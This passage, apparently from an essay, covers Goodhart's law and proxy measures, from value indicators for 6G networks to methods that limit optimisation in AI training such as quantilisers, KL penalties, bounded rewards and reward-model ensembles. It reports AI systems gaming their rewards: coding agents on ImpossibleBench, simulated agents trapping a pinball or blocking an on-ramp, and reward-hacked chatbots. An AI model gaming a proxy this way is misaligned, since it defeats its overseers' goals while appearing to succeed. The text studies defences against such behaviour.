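
School A does better with both groups but looks much worse overall, because most of its pupils belong to the group that passes less often. Manheim therefore recommends keeping some measures separate.

### Secrecy, chance and criteria chosen afterwards

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about. Pupils preparing for an exam, for example, know the subject but not the questions. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from AI coding agents cut their pass rate on impossible tasks almost to zero. But a secret measure motivates people only if they understand the goal, and it becomes less effective as they work out from the rewards what is measured. The people who keep the secret may also leak it, especially if their own superiors judge them by the results. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when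 used once and then replaced, as exam papers are. People may also reasonably object to being judged by a hidden standard they cannot check or contest.

With randomisation, everyone knows the possible measures but not which ones will count. Suppose a regulator tracks ten measures and pays a provider 5 for a good result on each of two. Polishing one measure without improving the service costs 1, and a repair that improves all ten costs 6. If the provider knows which two count, it can gain 8 by polishing both but only 4 by making the repair. If the regulator draws the two at random once the work is finished, each polished measure earns 1 on average, which just covers its cost. The repair still gains 4, so it is now the better choice. The drawbacks are that a random draw is as likely to pick a minor measure as an important one, and that two providers that did equally good work may get different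 payments.

With *post hoc specification*, evaluators choose the criteria after seeing the results, so they can ignore a measure that people have obviously gamed. But they can also choose criteria that favour their friends or justify a decision they've already made. Manheim suggests limiting evaluators to dropping or reweighting items on a list published in advance, or leaving the choice to an outsider. Either way, people find out late what they did well, so they learn less from it.

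Human judgement can catch things that no formula includes. Programmers who rate each other's work will notice a colleague who writes code quickly and badly. But ratings take time away from the work and encourage flattery. They also encourage backstabbing when colleagues compete for a fixed pot of rewards.

Secrecy, randomisation and late criteria make it harder for people to adjust their behaviour to a measure. They don't reduce the effect of luck, since a secret test can be as noisy as a public one. No method here deals reliably with extremal failure, because several measures that are accurate for ordinary options may all fail for extreme ones.

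### Pairing a target with a measure of the damage

A designer who knows what a target is likely to damage can measure that too. Manheim gives the example of sales staff who push customers too hard to meet a target. Sales figures look good, but repeat sales and customer satisfaction fall, so a company that tracks these can notice the problem early. For a broadband link, the natural measure to add to throughput is delay when the line is busy. On Jim Gettys's overloaded connection, throughput looked perfect and the fault was visible only in the delay.

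The designer can set a minimum for the second measure instead of giving it an exact weight. In the broadband example, a provider that maximises speed but must keep reliability at 7 or more delivers a service worth 14.1, almost the best possible. The minimum doesn't have to be exactly right, because any value from 5 to 9 gives a service worth at least 13.3, compared with 10 without one.

However, the provider will supply only the minimum. Manheim cites a similar problem with limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before. A pair of measures also protects only the two things it covers. If privacy uses resources too, a provider that optimises speed and reliability will still reduce privacy to its minimum, as the proof about incomplete lists of attributes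 shows.

### Keeping a measure for checking only

A second measure can be more useful if nobody optimises it. Suppose a buyer tests 200 connections once each and picks the one with the highest score. True quality and test error each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The winner's score averages about 3.9, but its true quality averages only about 1.9. If the buyer tests the winner again and the new error is unrelated to the first, the second score will also average about 1.9, making it an unbiased estimate of the winner's true quality.

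She could instead run both tests on all 200 connections and pick the one with the best average. This is a better way to choose, because the winner would be worth about 2.2. But its average score would overstate that at about 3.4, and she would have no unused test left to check it. AI developers face the same choice with exam questions they keep out of training. Each time they use the results to decide which version of a model to keep, they are partly optimising for those questions.

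Institutions tend to put checking measures to other uses. Manheim describes the Year 1 Phonics Check, a British test for six-year-olds that its developers validated for identifying children at risk of reading problems. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Similarly, American insurers use psychiatric diagnoses to decide what to pay for. If a patient's insurer covers treatment for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety, a doctor may be tempted to change the diagnosis, which then becomes less reliable as a medical record.

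### From performance to value in 6G networks

Network engineers judge designs by *key performance indicators* (KPIs), technical targets such as throughput or delay. European researchers planning 6G, the generation of mobile networks expected around 2030, want to add *key value indicators* (KVIs), which indicate a network's effect on a social value such as inclusion or trust. This is the fullest attempt in network design to measure what technical targets leave out.

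The idea has strong industry backing. *What societal values will 6G address?* (2022), a white paper by 6G-IA, the European Commission's partner association in 6G research, separates two questions about any use of a network: "What does it take?", which leads to KPIs, and "What does it give?", which leads to KVIs. An engineer can measure delay without talking to anyone, but a KVI depends on who uses a service and what they need from it, so 6G-IA wants users and experts in fields such as medicine to help define KVIs. The paper lists twelve values, including democracy, privacy, digital inclusion and environmental sustainability.

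The number of steps varies between versions of the method. The peer-reviewed one, by Wikström, Bledow and colleagues (2024), in *Key value indicators*, has five. Petersen (2024), in *Stream B/D Joint Workshop on KPIs and KVIs*, sets out seven for FIDAL, a European project that runs field trials of advanced mobile networks. An e-health service that 6G-IA invented as an example shows what most of them involve:

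1. Identify the people the service affects and what they need. Hospital care is expensive, especially in rural areas, and some patients feel safe only in hospital.
2. Choose the values at stake, here personal health and a sustainable society.
3. Assess how widely the service could affect those values, for example how much of the population might realistically use it.
4. Identify what would help or block it, such as network coverage, the price of a connection and subsidies for devices.
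5. Propose indicators, and decide when in the project to measure each. Candidates include the number of active users, the average gain in access to care and the fall in hospital stays.
6. Define the measures, meaning the data that would show whether an indicator has moved.
7. Evaluate the indicators, using data from trials and the views of users and outside experts.

FIDAL's work for the emergency services goes further towards measurement. The value is trust in a system, its networks and the way people govern it. The objective is that a team can complete a communication session wherever it is, and the indicator is how well users tolerate gaps in the service. Petersen pairs two measures of this, one technical and one a survey. The technical measure covers whether data arrive at the expected rate and how quickly users regain a lost connection. The survey asks users whether the service worked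 well enough for them to trust it. The target is for the two measures to match.

This pairing is useful because a reconnection time that looks short in a log may feel very long to a firefighter in a burning building. But a match shows only that the technical measure changes with trust. If faster reconnection raised users' trust from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale, the two measures could match perfectly while most users still distrusted the system. FIDAL would need a separate target for the level of trust, and later evidence on whether rescues went better.

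### What European projects measure

The Smart Networks and Services Joint Undertaking (SNS JU), the partnership that funds this research, asked its projects about their KVIs between July 2024 and April 2025. Its report, *6G KVIs* (2025), collects answers from 15 projects. The great majority had not settled how to validate their indicators or what targets to set. For many values, the projects resorted to measures close to existing KPIs. Work on environmental, social and economic sustainability was furthest ahead, partly because engineers have long had standards for saving energy and financial reasons to do so. Digital inclusion and cultural connection were among the least developed.

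Some of the answers show how far an indicator can be from its target:

| Project | Indicator | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 6G-EWOC | Injuries in urban traffic | Set up data flows through the network in under 60 seconds |
| 6G-EWOC | Injuries in urban traffic | A radar that detects objects and sends data at ranges under 200 metres |
| ENVELOPE | Accident rate | Half as many accidents as without its driver-assistance system, as judged by an expert |
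| SAFE-6G | Level of trustworthiness | Low, medium or high, linked to a long list of technical KPIs |
| TrialsNet | Users' reported confidence in devices and services | Not yet set |

A network that sets up data flows quickly might help cars warn each other of danger, but it could meet the 60-second target while injuries rose. Such targets are used for a practical reason: a short trial will probably see few injuries or none, so researchers cannot tell from a count whether their system prevents them. ENVELOPE's target is much closer to the value, but it relies on an expert's estimate.

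Even projects that named the same value often measured different things. Five projects gave answers on trust, which meant security features in the equipment to some and how users feel about the service to others. SNS JU points out that trust in the company behind a service differs from both and would need its own measure.

The 15 projects were those whose work was mature enough to answer, so the programme as a whole was probably less advanced. A separate review of the programme, SNS JU (2025), found that sustainability concerns often came second to technical feasibility, which the reviewers thought normal for early research. *Sustainability in Telecommunication Networks and Key Value Indicators* (Pintor, Atzori and Iera, 2025) surveyed the academic work and found no agreed list of KVIs and no settled way to turn them into network settings.

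None of this research shows that a KVI changed a design. The SNS JU questionnaire asked for indicators that had already driven technical work, but a 60-second target doesn't show that engineers would have built anything different without the indicator above it. McDermott wrote in *Value added, value displaced* (December 2025) that the KVI approach in 6G research "has yet to be implemented". That is too strong if implementation includes measurement, because TrialsNet (2025) had reported a month earlier that it had collected and analysed KVIs in its trials. It ran 22 trials of 13 uses of the network, its sub-projects ran another 56, and thousands of people took part. But collecting KVIs doesn't show that anyone acted on them. Better evidence would come from comparing a design before and after a KVI assessment, or from giving the same task to teams with and without one.

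In *6G Positioning and Sensing Through the Lens of Sustainability, Inclusiveness, and Trustworthiness*, Wymeersch, Chen and colleagues (2023) show how a key value indicator (KVI) could change a design. They modelled a network that locates its users within an area of 4 square kilometres. To make the values calculable, they used the accuracy that 95 per cent of users receive as a proxy for inclusiveness, and the number of base stations and the power they use as proxies for sustainability. Relaxing the target error from 10 to 30 centimetres allowed the base stations to transmit with a tenth of the power. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to consider this change, but many users would hardly notice the extra 20 centimetres. Nobody built the network, so the result shows only what the method could do.

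### Why a value indicator is still a proxy

Counting the use of a service is much easier than measuring the good it does. 6G-IA treats a KVI as the scale of a service's effect, so the value created is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the benefit of each use. It calls this benefit the "exchange rate", admits that it is unknown, and asks experts only to judge whether it is positive overall. If it is actually negative, a rising KVI means growing harm. The number of active e-health users would also rise if a hospital closed its walk-in clinic and left patients with no alternative.

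6G-IA also accepts that engineers can measure a KVI only after people start using the network, which is too late to guide the original design. Until then, engineers have to work on things that should eventually create value, such as coverage and low prices, and on KPIs linked to them. The method may lead them to choose better KPIs, but they will still be optimising KPIs.

The values also conflict. *Towards Sustainable 6G* (Merluzzi, Bouchet and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A resilient network needs spare equipment, which uses materials and energy that a leaner network would save. Sensors that make a street safer can also reveal who walks down it. In Wymeersch and colleagues' model, serving 95 per cent of users at a given accuracy took far more resources than serving half of them. Indicators can make these conflicts visible, but someone still has to decide how much energy a rural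 connection is worth. Combining the indicators into one score would hide that decision in the weight given to each indicator.

Engineers can improve an indicator of this kind, such as energy use per bit, without reducing the total energy use that affects the environment. Merluzzi and colleagues report that each generation of mobile networks cut the energy needed to transmit a bit to a tenth or less. Total energy use still rose because traffic grew even faster, by up to a hundredfold in a decade. If energy per bit falls to a tenth while traffic grows a hundredfold, total energy use rises tenfold. Traffic grew partly because better and cheaper service encouraged people to use more data.

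Companies can also use KVIs as advertising. 6G-IA itself warned of "value-washing", in which the industry uses the language of social value too freely, and recommended involving experts to prevent it. Petersen lists who should choose the values and who should confirm that an indicator reflects them as open questions. If the industry makes both decisions itself, it can choose indicators on which it already does well.

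### Calculating the indicators automatically

Working out KVIs by hand is slow, and different teams do it differently. Shokrnezhad, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *KPI2KVI*, built a system of AI agents to do this from a written description of a service. The agents interview the user, select relevant indicators from a fixed list and propose data to collect. They then calculate a value for each indicator, with lower and upper limits. If the user does not have a figure, the system can estimate one, and it records the figure as an estimate.

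The researchers illustrate this with a service for video appointments with doctors. Developers have identified ten privacy concerns and addressed an estimated seven to nine of them, so the privacy indicator is 80 per cent, with a range of 70 to 90. Users in a small pilot rate the service's security at 4.1 out of 5, which becomes 77.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first indicator would be easy to game. A developer that has addressed seven of ten concerns scores 70 per cent. If it leaves two of the unresolved concerns off the list, it scores 88 per cent, although users have no more privacy than before. The formula also gives a trivial concern the same weight as a serious one.

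Shokrnezhad and colleagues tested whether repeated runs gave similar results, how often the system finished without detected errors, and whether it chose the right categories of indicator. The full system did better than three simpler versions. These tests show that it can apply a formula consistently, but none of them compared its results with what happened to the users of a real service. Recording the assumptions helps outsiders check the calculation. But a tool that makes KVIs easy to produce also makes it easier to try several descriptions of a service and publish the one that scores best.

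### Adding discussion to the numbers

McDermott, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin writing in the technology assessment journal *TATuP*, thinks the problem lies in how the industry produces KVIs. Technical groups and companies model them on KPIs and often start from the United Nations' development goals, which are too general to show what a particular place needs. They tend to assume that 6G will do good and to play down its downsides. They seldom plan to measure effects long after a network opens, when lasting trends would appear.

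McDermott recounts that nineteenth-century engineers insulated undersea telegraph cables with latex from a South East Asian tree, and that demand for the latex nearly wiped out the species. A measure of how well the cables carried messages would have shown success but missed this wider effect.

As a remedy, McDermott proposes adding two forms of *technology assessment*, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. In the participatory form, citizens and other non-experts take part in the assessment. In the constructive form, people the technology will affect meet its developers and help shape it before changes become too expensive. For 6G, these people might include hospital staff, factory workers and residents near a trial site who worry about radiation. The developers would have to defend assumptions such as the belief that more connectivity is always good.

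This resembles the structured discussion that Manheim recommends for unclear or conflicting goals, and it likewise takes time. A company could also invite only people who already like its plans. McDermott gives no example of a network that such an assessment improved, so its value for 6G is as unproven as that of KVIs. However, it lets a nurse or a resident raise a problem that nobody had thought of measuring. Some problems will appear only once people use the network, so McDermott wants these discussions to continue after it opens.

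## Does limiting how hard a system optimises help?

A designer who cannot find a better proxy can optimise the existing one less hard. When Gao and colleagues trained chatbots against a reward model, the true score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have kept the gain. But it is difficult to know when to stop without a measure of the goal. Marklund and colleagues proved that a limited amount of optimisation can beat none, but not how much to use. Most methods for limiting optimisation therefore rely on a record of behaviour that people already trust, which is easier to get than a measure of the goal.

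### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as the chance that a careful person would take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the kept actions at random in proportion to its trusted probability. It imitates the careful person when q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, comes to choose the highest-scoring action that person would ever take.

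After discarding the rest of the distribution, the quantiliser scales up what is left so that the probabilities add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let h(a) be the harm done by action a, which is never negative, D(a) its trusted probability and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Then:

expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × trusted expected harm

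Suppose a careful engineer who adjusts a network's settings causes a serious outage once in 10,000 changes, and the speed score does not measure outages. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 100 changes. The rate reaches 1 in 100 only if every harmful change is among the top-scoring 1 per cent. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. An ordinary optimiser has no such limit, because it will make a harmful change every time if that change scores highest.

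Caution costs some of the proxy score. Suppose that scores under the trusted distribution are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that an outage costs 10 points the proxy does not count:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
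| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 0.003. As q falls below that, the possible harm grows faster than the score, and at q = 0.0001 the probability of an outage could be as high as 1. An optimiser that took the best of a million actions would score about 4.9, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gives up nearly half of that score.

The online post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that the quantiliser achieves the highest average proxy score of all methods that never multiply an action's probability by more than 1/q. Best-of-N sampling with 100 answers also never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 100, but in this example its average proxy score would be only 2.51, compared with the quantiliser's 2.67.

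### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the proxy can overstate an action's value by any amount but can understate it only by a limited amount. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose the engineer makes many slightly harmful changes but also, very rarely, a brilliant one whose value the speed score misses. The engineer's record looks fine on average, but a quantiliser might drop the brilliant changes and keep the harmful ones.

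If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be unlimited, only pure imitation guarantees anything. If benefits can be unlimited but harms cannot, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. *When to use quantilization* suggests that the first case would usually apply to a fully autonomous AI system, because its actions could have large good or bad effects for a long time. A quantiliser suits narrower jobs, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

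The limit also weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. A quantiliser that keeps the better half of the trusted distribution at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be under that distribution. MIRI says that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in the trusted distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value.

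Any system that aims for "good enough" might build a second system that optimises without limit, since this is an effective way to reach almost any target. A quantiliser limits this risk. If the trusted person would build such a system once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would build one at most once in 10,000.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, with recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, and the proxy was its distance to the right. An ordinary optimiser parked the car on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

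The quantilisers had better true performance than the optimisers on all three tasks. They were somewhat worse than plain imitation on two tasks, and clearly better only on the hopping task with q = 0.01. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, and the quantilisers did not beat imitation on it. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on the best-scoring recordings, so they only approximated the method in the theorem. The experiment is good evidence that limiting optimisation prevents the worst results, but weak evidence that it works better than copying people.

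### Penalising distance from the starting policy

Chatbot developers already have something like a trusted distribution, the policy before reinforcement learning. They usually use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to it during training. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its trusted distribution. But KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay well below 4.6 and still make some rare answers thousands of times more likely.

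Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much damage this can do when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. If training raises that share to 1 per cent, the mean score rises by at least 10. (The exact figure is about 20, because scores above 1,000 average 2,000.) The KL divergence is:

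0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence. The policy can get the same gain more cheaply by going for even rarer answers. The table compares this with an exponential distribution, which has a lighter tail:

| Chance of a score above t | Answers that become more common | Original share | New share | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | Scores above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
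| 1/t² | Scores above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ | Scores above 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 | About 10 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ | Scores above 1 million | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 nats |

With the exponential tail, going further into the tail doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain. Raising the mean by 10 takes at least about 7.6 nats, so a limit on KL divergence does limit the gain.

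Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. If the goal itself is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting one cannot serve it much better. The proxy score can then rise without limit while the goal gains almost nothing. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the term means only that the optimisation was useless, not that it did harm.

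They also prove that the penalty works when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed and independent. As in Marklund and colleagues' model, the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(M/β). Since M is the goal plus the discrepancy, this factor is the product of one factor for the goal and one for the discrepancy. The policy therefore raises the goal as much as it would without the discrepancy. If both are normal with a variance of 1 and β is 0.5, each rises by 2. The KL divergence is 4 nats, half of it wasted on the discrepancy. As the penalty weakens, the goal rises without limit if it has no upper bound.

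The catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to raise the score and the KL divergence together. They worry more about developers holding KL divergence at a fixed value. A policy trained this way can raise its score further by making its rare exploits more extreme. To stay within the limit, it must then either exploit less often or let its ordinary answers get worse, and once the average score is high, the second option lowers the score much less.

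### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 chatbot answers with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. The only ambiguous result was for the larger model on random text, which matters less because a chatbot rarely writes random text.

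Samples of this size give little information about answers as rare as one in a billion, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one they found scored about 2 points more than the chatbot's average answer. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a mean score about 0.02 higher than the chatbot's, and a KL divergence from the chatbot of about 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

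Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, which may seem odd if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because the discrepancy depends on the goal, whereas their reassuring theorem applies only when the two are independent. Whatever makes a reward model badly overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In either case, the KL penalty alone does not explain why training against reward models has worked as well as it has.

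The starting policy may also be less trustworthy than it looks, because it only predicts what people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base policy only predicts a trusted policy. Suppose an engineer would never delete a customer database. The engineer's records can't rule out deletion, so a model trained on them might give it a one-in-a-million probability. A policy of always deleting the database would then have a KL divergence of only about 14 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the real engineer. Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though their experiment with a language model suggests the problem is relevant in practice.

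### Penalising changes in the states a system reaches

A KL penalty on a policy's actions can fail to account for their consequences. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin in a simulator. Its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each moment the program gives slightly less insulin than a standard policy would, so its actions look almost the same, but over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

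Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in how often the system reaches each state and takes each action there. They measure the change with *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). To calculate it, they divide the new frequency of each state and action by its frequency under the trusted policy, average these ratios over what the new policy does, and subtract 1. If r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the trusted policy, they prove that

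gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Suppose that r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. The term after the minus sign is then 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 is certain to improve the goal by at least 0.375. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5, the formula guarantees nothing. A developer can check this without measuring the goal again, but needs to know r.

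Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare exploits more heavily, because it depends on the ratio of new to old frequency, while KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of that ratio. In the earlier example with the 1/t² tail, the two policies have KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015 nats, but both have a chi-squared divergence of about 100. A chi-squared penalty can still fail if the discrepancy has infinite variance because its tail is so heavy.

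Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward for four tasks, where higher is better:

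| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

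Both penalties prevented the disasters. In the glucose task, only the penalty on states and actions improved much on the trusted policy, achieving 86 per cent of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent, so staying near trusted behaviour can mean missing most of the possible improvement.

These figures overstate how well every method that uses a penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose that way. For chatbots that write a single answer, penalising states is the same as penalising actions, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared matters. There the true score was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Penalising states instead of actions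 should matter more for AI agents that take many steps.

### Stopping before the true reward turns down

The frequencies in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also help to explain why the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is then a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, because a system cannot be in two states at once and can reach some states only through others.

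We can picture this shape as a field on a map, where the proxy rises fastest to the east and the goal rises fastest to the north-east. Training moves the policy east from the middle of the field, and each step raises the proxy by 1 and the goal by 0.71. Then the policy reaches a wall that runs 60 degrees south of east. Sliding along the wall still raises the proxy by 0.5 per step, but it takes the policy mostly south, so each step lowers the goal by 0.26. If the wall had run only 30 degrees south of east, both the proxy and the goal would have kept rising.

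Each new wall turns the policy further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and the risk to the goal grows. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowing to decide when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between proxy and goal, and stops when the proxy's gain per step falls below sin θ times its gain away from any wall. For 45 degrees the threshold is 0.71 of that gain, so training stops at the first wall, where the fraction is 0.5, but would continue along the second, where it is 0.87.

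The rule is pessimistic because it has to protect every goal within 45 degrees of the proxy. If the goal had been to the south-east, sliding along the first wall would have raised it by 0.97 per step, but the rule would have prevented that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues did about 30,000 runs on small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of runs. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of problem and its size. In the other four-fifths of runs the true reward never fell, so stopping early could only reduce it. The proxies were made by mixing randomly drawn reward functions, so the 19.3 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often a designer's carefully chosen proxy would fail.

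The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A developer can estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. Computing the frequencies exactly is practical only for small problems, and approximating them for large ones may be slow and noisy.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A designer can also keep the training process as it is and reduce the reward for extreme scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training against a reward model. The method subtracts a reference answer's score from the new answer's score, converts the gap into the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer, and uses that probability as the reward. A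 gap of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, 3 gives 0.95 and 10 gives almost exactly 1. Going from 0 to 1 therefore raises the reward about five times as much as going from 3 to 10.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter chatbot with this reward and with several alternatives. Another AI model then compared its answers with those of the chatbot before reinforcement learning. A score of 50 means no change:

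| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score, unchanged | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0 |
| Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 |
| Probability of beating the reference answer | 70.8 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits rose with the average score, so there was no fixed ceiling. The collapse with the unchanged score was partly due to a very weak KL penalty (a weight of 0.005). In a separate comparison, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did a fixed ceiling. The table therefore overstates the advantage over a well-tuned penalty.

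On two other, larger models, training collapsed with an unbounded reward but stayed stable with a bounded one. On a third, neither collapsed and bounding the reward made little difference. Fu and colleagues say bounding the reward does little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training, and the levelling-off of the reward is a useful signal. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand. One preferred the trained model's answers in 70 per cent of them and the other in 71.5 per cent, close to the AI judge's 68.5 per cent.

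A ceiling of this kind helps in training, because a policy can no longer make up for many poor answers with one enormous score. It closes the gap in the KL penalty for the same reason. If no answer can score more than 1, raising the share of exploits to 1 per cent adds at most 0.01 to the mean. The ceiling makes no difference to best-of-N sampling, because the same answer still scores highest.

The ceiling must apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that a ceiling on the *average* score, combined with a KL penalty, makes things worse, because the policy can reach the ceiling with a few extreme answers and gains nothing by improving the rest. They also warn against using a ceiling where extreme results really occur. A share-trading program with capped rewards would get the same reward whether it lost a thousand pounds or a million.

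A reader's comment on *when to use quantilization* describes a similar scheme for teachers, who would get a fixed bonus if their pupils' test scores passed a threshold. A good teacher who cares about real learning and expects their pupils to pass the threshold anyway has no reason to teach to the test, but a weak teacher whose pupils are near the threshold still does.

### Combining several reward models

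Developers can also make extreme scores rarer by combining the scores of several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules: take the average score, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score one answer 6, 6 and 6, and another 10, 9 and 2. The second answer wins on the average, 7 to 6, but loses on the lowest score, 2 to 6. It also loses, 5.7 to 6, if the developer subtracts a tenth of the variance from the average.

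Using more reward models helps if their errors average out to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the true reward then approaches the best achievable level as models are added. The upper bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n for n models, so using four times as many models halves it. But developers often build the models from the same base model and similar data. If the models share a bias, training approaches the policy that scores best under that bias.

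Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much the sharing matters. If J judges' errors are equally variable and have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four real judges were worth only about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. Afrin and Shihab had to use another AI model as the standard of quality, and any mistake in the standard looks like an error that all the judges share.

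Rules that penalise disagreement among judges cannot detect an error that all the judges share, because it produces no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect it. If every judge overrates confident answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as accurate judges would give if those answers really were 2 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a check of the facts.

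They also compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems, where the correct answer was known. A weak model wrote the answers, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32. The simple average picked a correct answer for 12 of these problems, the best single judge for 9, and the lowest-score and disagreement rules for 13 each. These differences could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all possible choices of judge, five judges did slightly better than one, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less. Averaging several judges is an easy improvement, but it still failed to pick a correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

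### What each method needs and what it costs

| Method | What the designer needs | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution and an estimate of its hidden harm | The highest-scoring actions | Many decisions in a row, or large hidden benefits |
| KL penalty | A starting policy and a penalty weight | Some progress, even when the proxy is good | Heavy tails, or a discrepancy that depends on the goal |
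| Penalty on states | The states a trusted policy reaches, and how well proxy and goal correlate there | An extra network to train, and good strategies far from trusted ones | Trusted behaviour that is itself poor |
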